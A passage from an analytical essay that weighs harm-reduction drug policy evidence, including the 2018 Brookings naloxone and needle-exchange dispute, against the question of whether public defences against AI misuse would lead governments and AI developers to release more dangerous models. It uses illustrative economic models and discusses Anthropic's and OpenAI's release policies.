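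Neither team measured whether disapproval leads people to expect more risk-taking, and no experiment testing this has been found. Researchers could test this by describing the same safeguard, with the same facts about its benefits, for heroin and for skateboarding, then asking people how much more of each activity they expect. MacCoun gives a reason to suspect a link. Even people with firm moral objections tend to argue in public about consequences, and they may dismiss unwelcome studies as biased. *Moral foundations underpinning attitudes toward supervised consumption services across Canada's prairie provinces* similarly reports one researcher's impression, not a measured result, that figures on reversed overdoses rarely change opponents' minds.

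### The Brookings dispute of 2018

On December 7, 2018, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Research roundup*, a review of opioid research by the economists Jennifer Doleac, Anita Mukherjee and Molly Schnell. The review aimed to highlight studies that measure the causal effects of policies. It relied on Packham's early working paper for needle exchange and on Doleac and Mukherjee's own paper for naloxone. It warned that harm reduction might encourage riskier opioid use.

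Public-health researchers were furious. Filter (2018) reports that Leo Beletsky of Northeastern University urged Brookings to withdraw the article and send it to subject experts for review. Others complained that it left out decades of peer-reviewed research on needle exchange. Doleac asked critics to email her the studies she had missed and said she was willing to change her mind. She later told Filter that public health was full of people with "so little understanding of rigorous research methods".

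The insult obscured a sound argument that a large number of studies does not help if they share a flaw. Suppose a needle exchange leads clients to inject 5% more often, but clients under-report their injections by 8% after joining because they want to please the staff. Every survey will then tend to find a fall of about 3%, and thirty surveys will only make researchers more confident of the wrong answer. A comparison of deaths across counties does not depend on what clients say, but few of the older studies had examined overdose deaths across a whole population.

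Ricky Bluthenthal, a professor of preventive medicine, told VICE News that public health has to draw on many methods, and that Doleac and her colleagues would neither accept other methods as valid nor reflect on the weaknesses of their own. Brookings' *Evidence for addressing the opioid epidemic*, a reply on the think tank's own site, made a more careful case. It agreed that strong causal designs are essential, but argued that they mislead when researchers misunderstand the disease or how a program works in practice. It pointed out that studies measuring actual naloxone use had found fewer deaths. It said it was "jumping the gun" to conclude from one unpublished paper that needle exchange programs did more harm than good, and conceded that there were few good studies of supervised consumption sites.

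Economists were on both sides of the quarrel. Richard Frank, a professor of health economics, complained that the three economists "appear not to read anything that's not published by an economist". Economists also later produced the work that most weakened the naloxone result.

Brookings revised the article on December 11 and again in February 2019. The December version said the research "credibly establishes a causal effect". The February version dropped that claim and cited older reviews that had found no harm from needle exchange. A spokesperson said Brookings did not endorse Doleac's response to her critics.

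The critics of the original article were right that policymakers needed to know that most earlier research pointed the other way, and that the warning rested on two working papers, one by two of the article's three writers. The economists were also right that the older studies could not rule out a rise in overdose deaths. Later evidence on naloxone has favoured the critics, but Packham's question about needle exchange in the fentanyl years is still unanswered.

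### Overstatements by supporters

Some supporters responded to weak evidence of risk compensation by denying that there was any. Alex Gertner, then a doctoral student in North Carolina, wrote that there was "no evidence" that harm reduction increases risky drug use, since its purpose is to help people reduce risky behaviour. But a program's purpose does not determine its effects. VICE News compared randomized trials of needle exchange and naloxone to testing parachutes by making some people jump without one. That is a fair reason not to withhold naloxone from a control group, but the economists were asking roughly whether people take risks more often when they have protection.

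Officials overstated their case too. Shalala used the word "proven" and Satcher used "conclusive", but researchers had too little data about new injectors to justify either word. Sebelius cited the finding that new exchange users were five times as likely as non-users to enter treatment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was still repeating it in 2023, although exchange users may already have been more willing to seek help.

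A safeguard could also backfire in theory. *Harm Reduction*, an economics working paper, models products such as e-cigarettes that replace a more harmful addictive product. Opponents fear that people who used neither will start with the safer product and later move to the more harmful one. MacCoun thinks that syringe and condom programs probably reduce harm without an offsetting rise in risk, but he finds the evidence less consistently favourable for tobacco. Supporters who claim that safeguards cannot change behaviour also weaken their own position, because one good study showing a small increase in risky behaviour would refute it. The claim that any increase is too small to cancel the benefit could still be true after such a study.

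### The federal position in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the federal substance-abuse agency SAMHSA (2025) issued a letter ending support for "poorly defined so-called 'harm reduction' activities". The letter still allowed spending on drug-checking equipment, according to the Network for Public Health Law. Federal rules already barred direct funding of needle programs, as Talking Points Memo's *‘Ugly Language’ and Nervous Funders* points out, but some nervous funders told programs to stop work that the order did not prohibit.

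In a second letter, on April 24, 2026, SAMHSA (2026) reaffirmed its "clear shift away from harm reduction". It now also refused to pay for fentanyl test strips, which show whether a drug contains fentanyl, because they are "intended for use by people using drugs" (KGOU, *Federal changes leave Oklahoma fentanyl test strip program in limbo*, 2026). The federal government had promoted the strips since 2021, and Oklahoma's mental health department had filled 56,635 requests for them in 2023.

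This objection differs from the one in the older law. Congress had asked whether needle exchange *encouraged* drug use, which researchers could investigate. SAMHSA objects to practices that *facilitate* drug use, and no study of behaviour could answer that objection, because a syringe facilitates an injection even if the person would have injected anyway.

*‘A Hard Time’ as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses* (Sisk, 2026) reports that the administration also contends that drug testing promotes drug use. That could happen if a negative result reassured someone who would otherwise have skipped a dose. But a test strip does not make the drug safer, so it helps only people who act on the warning. The early research cited in the 2019 reply to the Brookings economists found that users were keen to avoid fentanyl and willing to change what they took.

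SAMHSA's funding rules seem to reflect a refusal to assist drug use more than a worry about risk compensation. According to the Partnership to End Addiction, the agency's grants can still buy naloxone, wound care supplies, needle disposal kits and home tests for HIV and hepatitis, but not syringes, pipes or test strips for drug users. Most of the approved items help people after they have taken drugs, while the refused ones are used before or during drug-taking. If risk compensation were the main concern, naloxone should have been among the first items cut, because it does far more than a test strip to make an overdose survivable and is the subject of the best-known claim that a safeguard encourages opioid use. The agency also lets health professionals use federally funded strips in their work, although a strip gives the same information whoever holds it.

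## How far the drug evidence applies to dangerous AI capabilities

A person who injects drugs takes the risk, receives the clean needle and suffers most of the harm if something goes wrong. With a dangerous AI capability, these roles usually belong to different parties. A company releases a system, a government permits the release, a criminal misuses the system and a stranger gets hurt. The drug studies are a much better guide to some of these parties than to others, so each needs a separate comparison.

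### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) splits the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Capability restriction acts on the first two steps, while societal adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. The criminal sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files and sells the files to a foreign state.

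| Type of measure | What it reduces | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts at harmful use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; punish offenders |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let few people open sensitive files |
| Remedy | The damage after a success | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer is misled |

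The three types multiply. If each halves the quantity it acts on, an eighth of the original damage remains.

Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to restriction, and expect restriction to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to students and vaccine researchers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language version of the argument, describes adaptation as half of a "dual-approach" and compares it to road safety, where deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

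The proposal by Bernardi and colleagues is partly meant to allow more open release of models. They argue that a well-defended society could enjoy more of the benefits of these models. Some of the extra releases that an opponent would count as risk compensation are therefore an intended benefit, much as a quicker journey is a benefit to the driver of a safer car. Risk compensation counts against the proposal only if the extra releases do more harm than good, or if the people who allow them overestimate the defences.

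These defences would be easy to overestimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes resilience as an additional layer of protection beside technical safeguards and companies' own risk management. It sorts resilience measures by whether they help society to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For a biological attack, these might be screening of synthetic DNA orders, early detection and quarantine, vaccine stockpiles, and stronger international rules. The report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Drug researchers had a fair idea of how well a sterile needle or a dose of naloxone works, but nobody knows how much most AI defences reduce the harm from each risky act. We therefore don't know how much risk-taking would have to rise to cancel out their benefit.

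### Who has raised the objection

Detailed statements of the moral-hazard objection to adaptation are hard to find. The resilience chapter by Bengio and colleagues does not discuss it. The closest example is *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a post on the forum LessWrong that supports adaptation but warns that better defences in the leading AI countries are no "blank cheque" for releasing dangerous models. Many poorer countries lack the hospitals, technical staff and trusted institutions that adaptation depends on. The post describes a hypothetical region whose attempts to build a digital bank fail because rivals keep hacking it with AI systems obtained from abroad.

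*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Peltzman's argument about drivers, and its readers discussed whether the argument applies to AI safety work. One replied that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint" beforehand, a condition the HPV vaccine did not meet, and did not see such restraint in AI development at the time. But there was at least some restraint by 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

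### Careless users resemble drivers

An office worker who trusts the spam filter may stop looking closely at emails, just as a driver with a seat belt may go a little faster. Suppose staff receive 1,000 phishing messages a year and fall for 5% of them, causing 50 breaches. A filter then stops 90% of the messages. If staff stay as careful as before, the remaining 100 messages cause 5 breaches, so the filter prevents 45. If they become twice as likely to fall for each message, there are 10 breaches, and the offset share is 11% (5 of those 45). Staff would have to fall for half of the remaining messages to cancel the filter's whole benefit.

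The car and drug studies are reasonably good evidence here, and they suggest that some users will become less careful, especially if they know about the safeguard and were being careful because of the danger it removes. Filters that users don't see should cause less of this than a warning label they learn to rely on. Compensation schemes, which Bernardi and colleagues list under remedy, are more of a concern because they create moral hazard in the strict sense, as car insurance does.

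Businesses may respond more strongly to safeguards than individuals do. A firm that lets an AI system run with less human checking can undercut a more cautious competitor, so it is more like a racing driver than a commuter. Racing drivers probably lose more of the benefit of safety improvements to riskier driving than commuters do.

### Attackers have less to gain

A safeguard for drug users makes the risky act more attractive by reducing the harm it might do them, whereas a defence against an attacker usually makes an attack less attractive because it reduces what the attacker can expect to gain.

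If a criminal spends $1,000 on a phishing campaign that has a 4% chance of bringing in $50,000, the expected return is $2,000, so the campaign is profitable on average. If staff training and email warnings cut the chance to 1%, the expected return falls to $500 and the criminal loses money on average. Of 100 such campaigns, 4 would be expected to succeed before the defence and 1 afterwards. If half of the criminals also give up, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5. The defence has prevented 3.5 successful attacks instead of the 3 its designers expected, an offset share of about minus 17%.

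Military strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. Bernardi and colleagues divide avoidance in the same way, into making a harmful act harder and punishing those who commit it. Denial probably matters more against terrorist groups, which they note may have little fear of retaliation.

Whether remedies deter attackers depends on what the attackers want. Offline backups let a hospital rebuild its computers without paying a ransom, so they reduce a blackmailer's income. Insurance for theft victims, however, doesn't reduce what the thief gains.

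Deterrence can also fail. If AI lowers the cost of the campaign from $1,000 to $100, a 1% chance of $50,000 is profitable again, and a criminal who wants the same income as before could run four times as many campaigns, which would cancel the defence exactly. Others might switch to more destructive methods or to victims with weaker defences, including those in the countries at issue in the LessWrong post. Still, none of this is risk compensation of the kind drug researchers have looked for. Whether heroin users inject more when needles are clean is almost no evidence of whether criminals attack more when their targets are better protected.

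### Governments might restrict less

A government that believes its hospitals, power grids and laboratories are well protected might allow the release of models it would otherwise have blocked. This is the most serious form of the objection, because one such decision can affect everyone. (Developers face a similar temptation, which needs separate treatment.)

There are political reasons to expect it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends resilience partly because it is "highly tractable", whereas slowing AI development is politically contentious. A minister could easily treat resilience measures as a reason not to pursue a slowdown. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan openly argue for something like this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which says governments should invest in resilience instead of imposing "extraordinary" restrictions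 on what AI companies can release. They think such restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and would have to become steadily more intrusive to do even that.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the few months, a government that swaps restrictions for defences gives up little. They also describe the opposite form of complacency, in which a government that relies on restrictions may neglect its defences. The damage will then be greater when a cheaper way of training models makes the restrictions useless. They think this is the more likely mistake in the United States, because a president can impose restrictions by executive order, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Spending figures are consistent with their view, and few governments are likely to think such sums have made their defences sufficient. Bengio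 and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

Developers might later release more dangerous models because society seems better prepared for them, and they would have trouble knowing whether it was prepared enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's resilience, such as medical stockpiles and the number of cybersecurity professionals, that could inform risk assessments before a model's release. A trial of the method on Australia had no standard for what counted as adequate. Many of its sources were rankings, which can show that a country is better prepared than others but not that it is prepared enough. A high score could therefore encourage developers to release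 a model without showing that the release was safe, although the paper presents the framework only as a preliminary input.

Bernardi and colleagues compare restricting AI capabilities to cutting emissions, and societal adaptation to AI to adjusting to the warming that still occurs, for example with flood defences. Some people fear that climate adaptation, or geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight), would weaken the will to cut emissions. Researchers can test part of this by telling some survey respondents about geoengineering and then asking all respondents how strongly they support emission cuts. They cannot randomly assign flood defences to governments and measure the effect on emissions, so experiments on the public are only indirect evidence about states. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation,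 which shows that governments do both but not how much they would have spent on cutting emissions if they had not funded adaptation.

Drug policy offers some fairly reassuring evidence about whether governments relax restrictions when safeguards work. The Clinton administration accepted that needle exchange worked but did not relax any drug law, and Swiss voters backed heroin treatment but refused to legalize drugs. However, many voters support drug bans on moral grounds, which remain when drug use becomes safer. Restrictions on AI rest much more on the danger alone, and they cost companies money, so a government would probably give them up more readily than drug bans.

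### Other differences and which way they cut

Drug users mostly endanger themselves, whereas the harm from AI falls largely on third parties. This should make risk compensation smaller, since people who wouldn't suffer the harm were probably not holding back for fear of it. But any compensation that does occur is harder to excuse, because the victims gain nothing from it. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year, half of them in countries that then adopt defences that stop 90% of incidents, and half in countries with no defences. If the defences encourage 20% more releases, which would cause 20% more incidents if nothing stopped them, then incidents in the defended countries fall from 500 to 60. The world total falls by about a third, but incidents in the undefended countries rise from 500 to 600.

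Demand for AI does not come from addiction. Dependent heroin users respond to prices and risks, but presumably less freely than a company comparing two business plans, so studies of drug users may understate how strongly AI users would respond. But extra AI use is worth more than extra drug use, since many people would count an additional medical discovery as a benefit and few would say the same of an additional heroin injection.

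Only a few companies and governments decide which powerful models to release, so their decisions don't average out as those of thousands of drug users do, and researchers can't compare them as they compare counties. A single reckless company or government could undo the caution of the rest. These decision-makers also follow new defences closely and can plan for them before they exist, which suggests that safeguards would lead them to take on more extra risk than drug users do. However, rules on which models may be released, and to whom, are easier to enforce against ten companies than drug laws are against a million users.

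AI capabilities change within months, while the drug studies took years. Alexeev's 2026 replication concerns naloxone laws that states began passing more than a decade earlier. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an article for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba calls speed the critical difference from earlier technologies, since people had millennia to learn to live with fire and decades with electricity. This speed makes the favourable drug findings less useful, because a defence can weaken before anyone has measured how people respond to it. Fentanyl weakened naloxone in this way, and a smaller rise in risky acts is enough to cancel the benefit of a weaker defence.

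A mistake may also be impossible to correct. A city can close a drug consumption site that attracts trouble, but nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once a developer has published them. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases even if each increase looks acceptable. Five releases that each raise the total risk by 5% together raise it by 28%. Irreversibility does not make people more likely to respond to safeguards by taking more risks, but it makes it unwise to wait and see whether they do.

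### When defences miss the worst case

A defence can prevent most incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose developers make 10 major releases a year. Each release leads to 100 ordinary incidents, such as frauds and minor cyberattacks, and carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. New defences stop 90% of the ordinary incidents but leave the chance of a catastrophe from each release unchanged. Governments see the improvement and allow 20% more releases.

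| | No defences | Defences, same releases | Defences, 20% more releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Ordinary incidents a year | 1,000 | 100 | 120 |
| Chance of a catastrophe each year | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.19% |

For ordinary incidents the offset share is about 2%, a very good result by the standards of drug research. But the risk of catastrophe has risen by about 20%, and nothing offsets that increase because the defences never reduced this risk. Whether the defences did good overall depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. They prevent 880 ordinary incidents a year and add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, so expected harm goes up if one catastrophe is worse than about 445,000 ordinary incidents. A pandemic that killed millions would easily be worse than that if the typical ordinary incident were a stolen password.

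A government could not detect the added risk of catastrophe from experience, because the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 90% without the extra releases and 89% with them. It would see an 88% fall in incidents in its records and conclude that its policy was working.

Biological weapons are the most likely real case. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that designing and deploying a bioweapon with AI may be much easier than getting a vaccine to a whole population. But Kapoor and Narayanan in effect reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can block those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some defences may work even against the worst case. In the example, cutting the chance of catastrophe per release by a sixth would cancel the effect of the extra releases. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards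 Against Misuse* (2025) notes that resilience measures tend to be specific to one risk, so success against phishing is no evidence of safety from a pandemic.

The example assumes that each extra release is as dangerous as the earlier ones. A model that only matches what people can already download would add less danger. The 20% is also an assumption, as no study has measured how much more a government would permit.

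### Safeguards beside a ban

The second column of the table has no extra releases, so no added harm offsets the benefit of the defences. A restriction that held releases at 10 a year would have the same result, whatever people thought of the defences. Most of the drug programs operated under roughly this condition. Heroin remained illegal throughout, and the consumption sites mostly relied on narrow legal exemptions, so the ban's deterrents stayed in place.

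The reassuring findings on drug use therefore come from safeguards that were added to a ban, and they do not show what would happen if safeguards replaced it. Peter Reuter saw no way to predict how far legalisation would increase drug use, and the needle exchange studies do not make this easier to predict. Seat belts, HPV vaccination and PrEP did not replace a ban either, since driving and sex were not banned.

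Bernardi and colleagues' proposal to adapt as well as restrict is thus much closer to what the drug studies tested than Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal to adapt instead of imposing strong restrictions. The same is true of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would let developers release models more openly only as they demonstrate safety, while society invests in preparedness. Kapoor and Narayanan may still be right, but they would need other evidence, such as the history of computer security, in which they say patching and bug bounties did more good than restricting access to computers.

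The match is imperfect even for the combined approach. Drug laws forbid both supply and use. In AI, the equivalent of a ban on supply is capability restriction, which is much weaker than drug prohibition, while punishing a fraudster who misuses a model counts as avoidance, a part of adaptation. Bengio and colleagues report that most of companies' risk management is still voluntary, and anyone can download an open model. If the drug programs had little effect on drug use partly because prohibition was already limiting it, defences against AI could have a larger effect on risk-taking where no comparable restriction is in force.

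## Whether better public defences would lead AI developers to release more dangerous models

A developer that expects banks to block more fraud and laboratories to screen more DNA orders has less reason to hold back a model that could help people commit fraud or make biological weapons. It might then release models dangerous enough to cancel the benefit of those defences. Nobody has measured this response, so the argument rests on economic models and on the reasons a few companies have given for their release decisions.

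### A model of one developer's choice

The Effective Altruism Forum essay whose readers debated "meaningful restraint" in AI development contains a short model of the problem. A single developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, represented by a number C. Another number, S, stands for safety work by people outside the company, which the developer takes as given. The essay is mainly about technical safety research, but public defences that make any given system less dangerous would have the same effect. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

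survival = exp(−C/S)

which falls as capability rises and recovers as safety improves. With C = 1 and S = 2, survival is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

A catastrophe leaves the developer with nothing. If all goes well it gets C + k, where k is the value of life without the system. Its expected payoff is therefore

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small addition to C raises the second factor in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the first in proportion to 1/S. The developer gains from adding capability as long as C + k is smaller than S, so its best choice is

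C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k.

Suppose k is 1 and outside safety work doubles S from 2 to 4. If the developer kept C at 1, survival would rise from 61% to 78%. But the developer now prefers C = 3, so capability triples while safety only doubles, and survival falls to 47%. The offset share is about 178%.

The table continues the calculation, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

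| Safety (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Without a limit on capability, every improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely, although the chance of survival never drops below 37%. With the limit, the developer stops adding capability once S reaches 4, so any further safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. A developer might reach such a limit because it cannot build a more capable system, or because that system would not earn enough to cover its cost.

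The value of life without the system, k, matters because it gives the developer something to lose. If k is 0, survival is 37% at every level of safety, which is the complete compensation that Wilde's theory of constant risk predicts for drivers. If k is above 0, the developer starts out more cautious and so can reduce its caution by more as safety improves.

### How far fear of harm holds developers back

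The result therefore depends on the gap between the system a developer deploys and the one it would deploy if danger were not a concern. If the gap is wide, safety work can lead the developer to deploy a much more capable system, but a developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response.

Aviation illustrates both situations. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. The first safety improvements made mass air travel possible, which led to more deaths. Later improvements cut the risk of each flight without making pilots reckless, since recklessness would save them only a few minutes. The essay similarly suggests that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it might eventually have more users and cause more deaths than alcohol does now. This is a guess about a far larger change than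 any the drug researchers studied.

The reader who saw little restraint in AI development thought restraint might never appear, in which case safety work could only help. The essay's writer expected restraint to grow once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The reader added that much safety research investigates how dangerous systems are. This helps developers agree on the risks, which makes the most optimistic company less likely to press ahead alone. Public defences don't have this advantage, and could widen the disagreement if companies differ about how well the defences work.

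Overestimating the defences makes matters worse. Suppose new defences raise S from 2 to 3 but the developer believes they have raised it to 4. It chooses C = 3, and survival falls to exp(−1), or 37%, instead of the 51% that would follow from a correct estimate. Another reader concluded that people should publicise when a safety measure achieves less than developers think. Delay helps, because a more capable model takes time to build, so new defences reduce the danger from existing models before any developer can respond.

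### When the public bears the harm

In the essay's model, a catastrophe destroys the developer along with everyone else. Most harm from fraud, cyberattacks or a local outbreak would instead fall on strangers, and would affect the developer only through lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation.

In an invented example, a developer can earn $2 billion from a cautious version of a model or $2.5 billion from a bold one. The cautious version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the public $100 billion, and the bold version has a 3% chance. Public defences then halve both chances. The developer's choice depends on how much of the damage a court would make it pay for.

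| Share of damage the developer pays | Choice before the defences | Expected damage | Choice after the defences | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Bold | $3.0 billion | Bold | $1.5 billion |
| 30% | Cautious | $1.0 billion | Bold | $1.5 billion |
| 100% | Cautious | $1.0 billion | Cautious | $0.5 billion |

The bold version earns the developer an extra $0.5 billion with or without the defences. Without them, it adds $2 billion in expected damage, so the developer prefers the cautious version if it would have to pay more than a quarter of that damage. With them, the bold version adds only $1 billion, so the developer prefers caution only if it would have to pay more than half. The defences backfire when the developer's share of the damage is between a quarter and a half, because the law then no longer gives it enough reason to choose the cautious version. A developer that pays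 nothing would release the bold version either way, so the public keeps the full benefit of the defences.

This is a reason to review liability whenever defences improve, but not a reason to reject partial liability, which had kept expected damage at $1 billion instead of $3 billion until the defences arrived.

Regulation can fail in the same way if it limits risk rather than capability. A regulator that permits any release with at most a 1.5% chance of disaster would block the bold version before defences improved and allow it afterwards. If it banned the bold version outright, expected damage would fall to $0.5 billion. The ban could still be the worse rule if the bold version would bring its users and developer more than $1 billion in extra benefits, because these would exceed the extra damage, though the people who suffered the damage might not share in them.

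### Rivals and the pressure to release

Competition gives developers another reason to trade added safety for speed, much as it leads racing drivers to compensate more than commuters do. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough lets each company make its existing system safer or build a riskier one without accepting more danger than before. If each company expects its rivals to choose performance, it may do the same, and the whole benefit can disappear.

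In this model, companies that ignore safety are already at their maximum performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. Companies that are somewhat careful can still speed up, so small improvements may not reduce risk at all. Public defences might therefore do the most good where developers are most reckless, by the same logic as in the liability example.

The two models differ on how often safety work does more harm than good. The essay treats this as the typical result when life without the system is worth having and fear keeps capability far below its limit. Modeling Cooperation consider it "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in their model it requires a particular formula for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. The essay's formula makes the second assumption too, since doubling S always allows a system to be twice as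 capable and just as safe. Many public defences protect against only one danger, so they don't fit this assumption. A phishing filter, for example, would give a well-informed developer little reason to release a model that can break into power stations.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about races between states, found that safety improvements can first raise and then lower total risk. The turning point comes sooner when rivals are bitter enemies, because they are more willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway and so have less restraint for a safety improvement to undo. A state that is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up, while one that is far behind may give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race also chose the unsafe option more often when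 they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that a trailing company's decision may depend more on its position than on how well hospitals or banks can defend themselves, although a player in a laboratory game has far less at stake than a company.

A race can also be so intense that developers already show hardly any restraint, in which case better public defences would probably not make them much more reckless. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which companies keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Each company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

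Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. The laboratories hurry partly because each bears only part of the danger it creates, but in this calibration the main reason is that they are competing to finish first.

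The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race that fast. The model still helps show how public defences might matter, because a laboratory in it slows down only if an extra month removes enough danger to justify the delay. If public defences had already removed some of that danger, the extra month would bring less benefit, and any laboratory able to speed up would have more reason to do so.

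These conclusions depend heavily on what each model assumes about the race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Revealing rivals' capabilities had two opposing effects on risk. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of related work, warns against changing one's views too much because of any one model, including its own.

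### When weak rules reduce a developer's own safety work

A developer could also respond to outside safeguards by spending less on its own safety work, without making its AI model any more capable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility with a model of two companies. One builds a general-purpose system, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Each pays for its own safety work, and they share the revenue.

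Suppose that without regulation the developer does 6 units of safety work and the health-care company adds 4, for a total of 10. The government then requires the health-care company to sell a product with at least 9. The developer knows that its partner must reach 9, so it cuts its own work to 3 and leaves the partner to add 6. The product now has 9 units of safety instead of 10. These invented figures follow the mechanism in the paper, where rules on the downstream company backfire only if they require no more safety than the companies would have achieved anyway.

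Laufer and colleagues prove that such backfiring rules exist for a broad class of cost functions, as long as the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Rules that apply only to the general-purpose developer do not backfire in their model. Suitable minimum standards for both companies can improve safety and let both earn more, since each knows that the other can't leave all the safety work to it.

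Public defences, like the health-care company, act after the developer and deal with the danger it leaves behind. Unlike the company, hospitals and banks are not legally required to make up for whatever the developer neglects, so a developer that relied on them could leave a larger gap than in the paper's model. But it would save less if customers or courts blamed it for the result.

### What Anthropic's release rules count

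Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise in February. The company now distinguishes what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

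Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". One critic in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the earlier policy had read as unconditional, and that making it depend on other companies was a massive change.

The policy takes rivals' releases into account through what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, which estimates how much danger its own systems add to the unavoidable danger from other companies' systems. If a rival's model already enables 100 criminals to carry out a fraud, a second model with the same abilities might enable only another 5, even though it would look as dangerous as the first if judged alone. Anthropic must explain such comparisons in its published risk reports and acknowledge when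 the absolute danger is significant. If the comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Anthropic has also made two commitments that favour caution. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic kept the clause on marginal risk but added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

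There is no comparable clause for public defences. They could still affect a release decision, because Anthropic recommends that developers show their models will not make users significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. DNA screening that stopped most attackers from getting materials would make that easier to show. Risk reports also have a category for any other relevant considerations, which could include public defences. However, most of the measures Anthropic expects developers to need are ones they would take themselves, such as restricting what a model will do and protecting it from theft. For the most serious biological and chemical threats, Anthropic promises to recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to attacks, but it does not make release depend on governments adopting them.

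Better public defences could also influence Anthropic's releases indirectly. If they encouraged a rival to release a more dangerous model, that release would lower the marginal risk of Anthropic's next model, and Anthropic might then release that model too.

### Restraint and release at OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is clearer evidence that danger can delay a release. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step.

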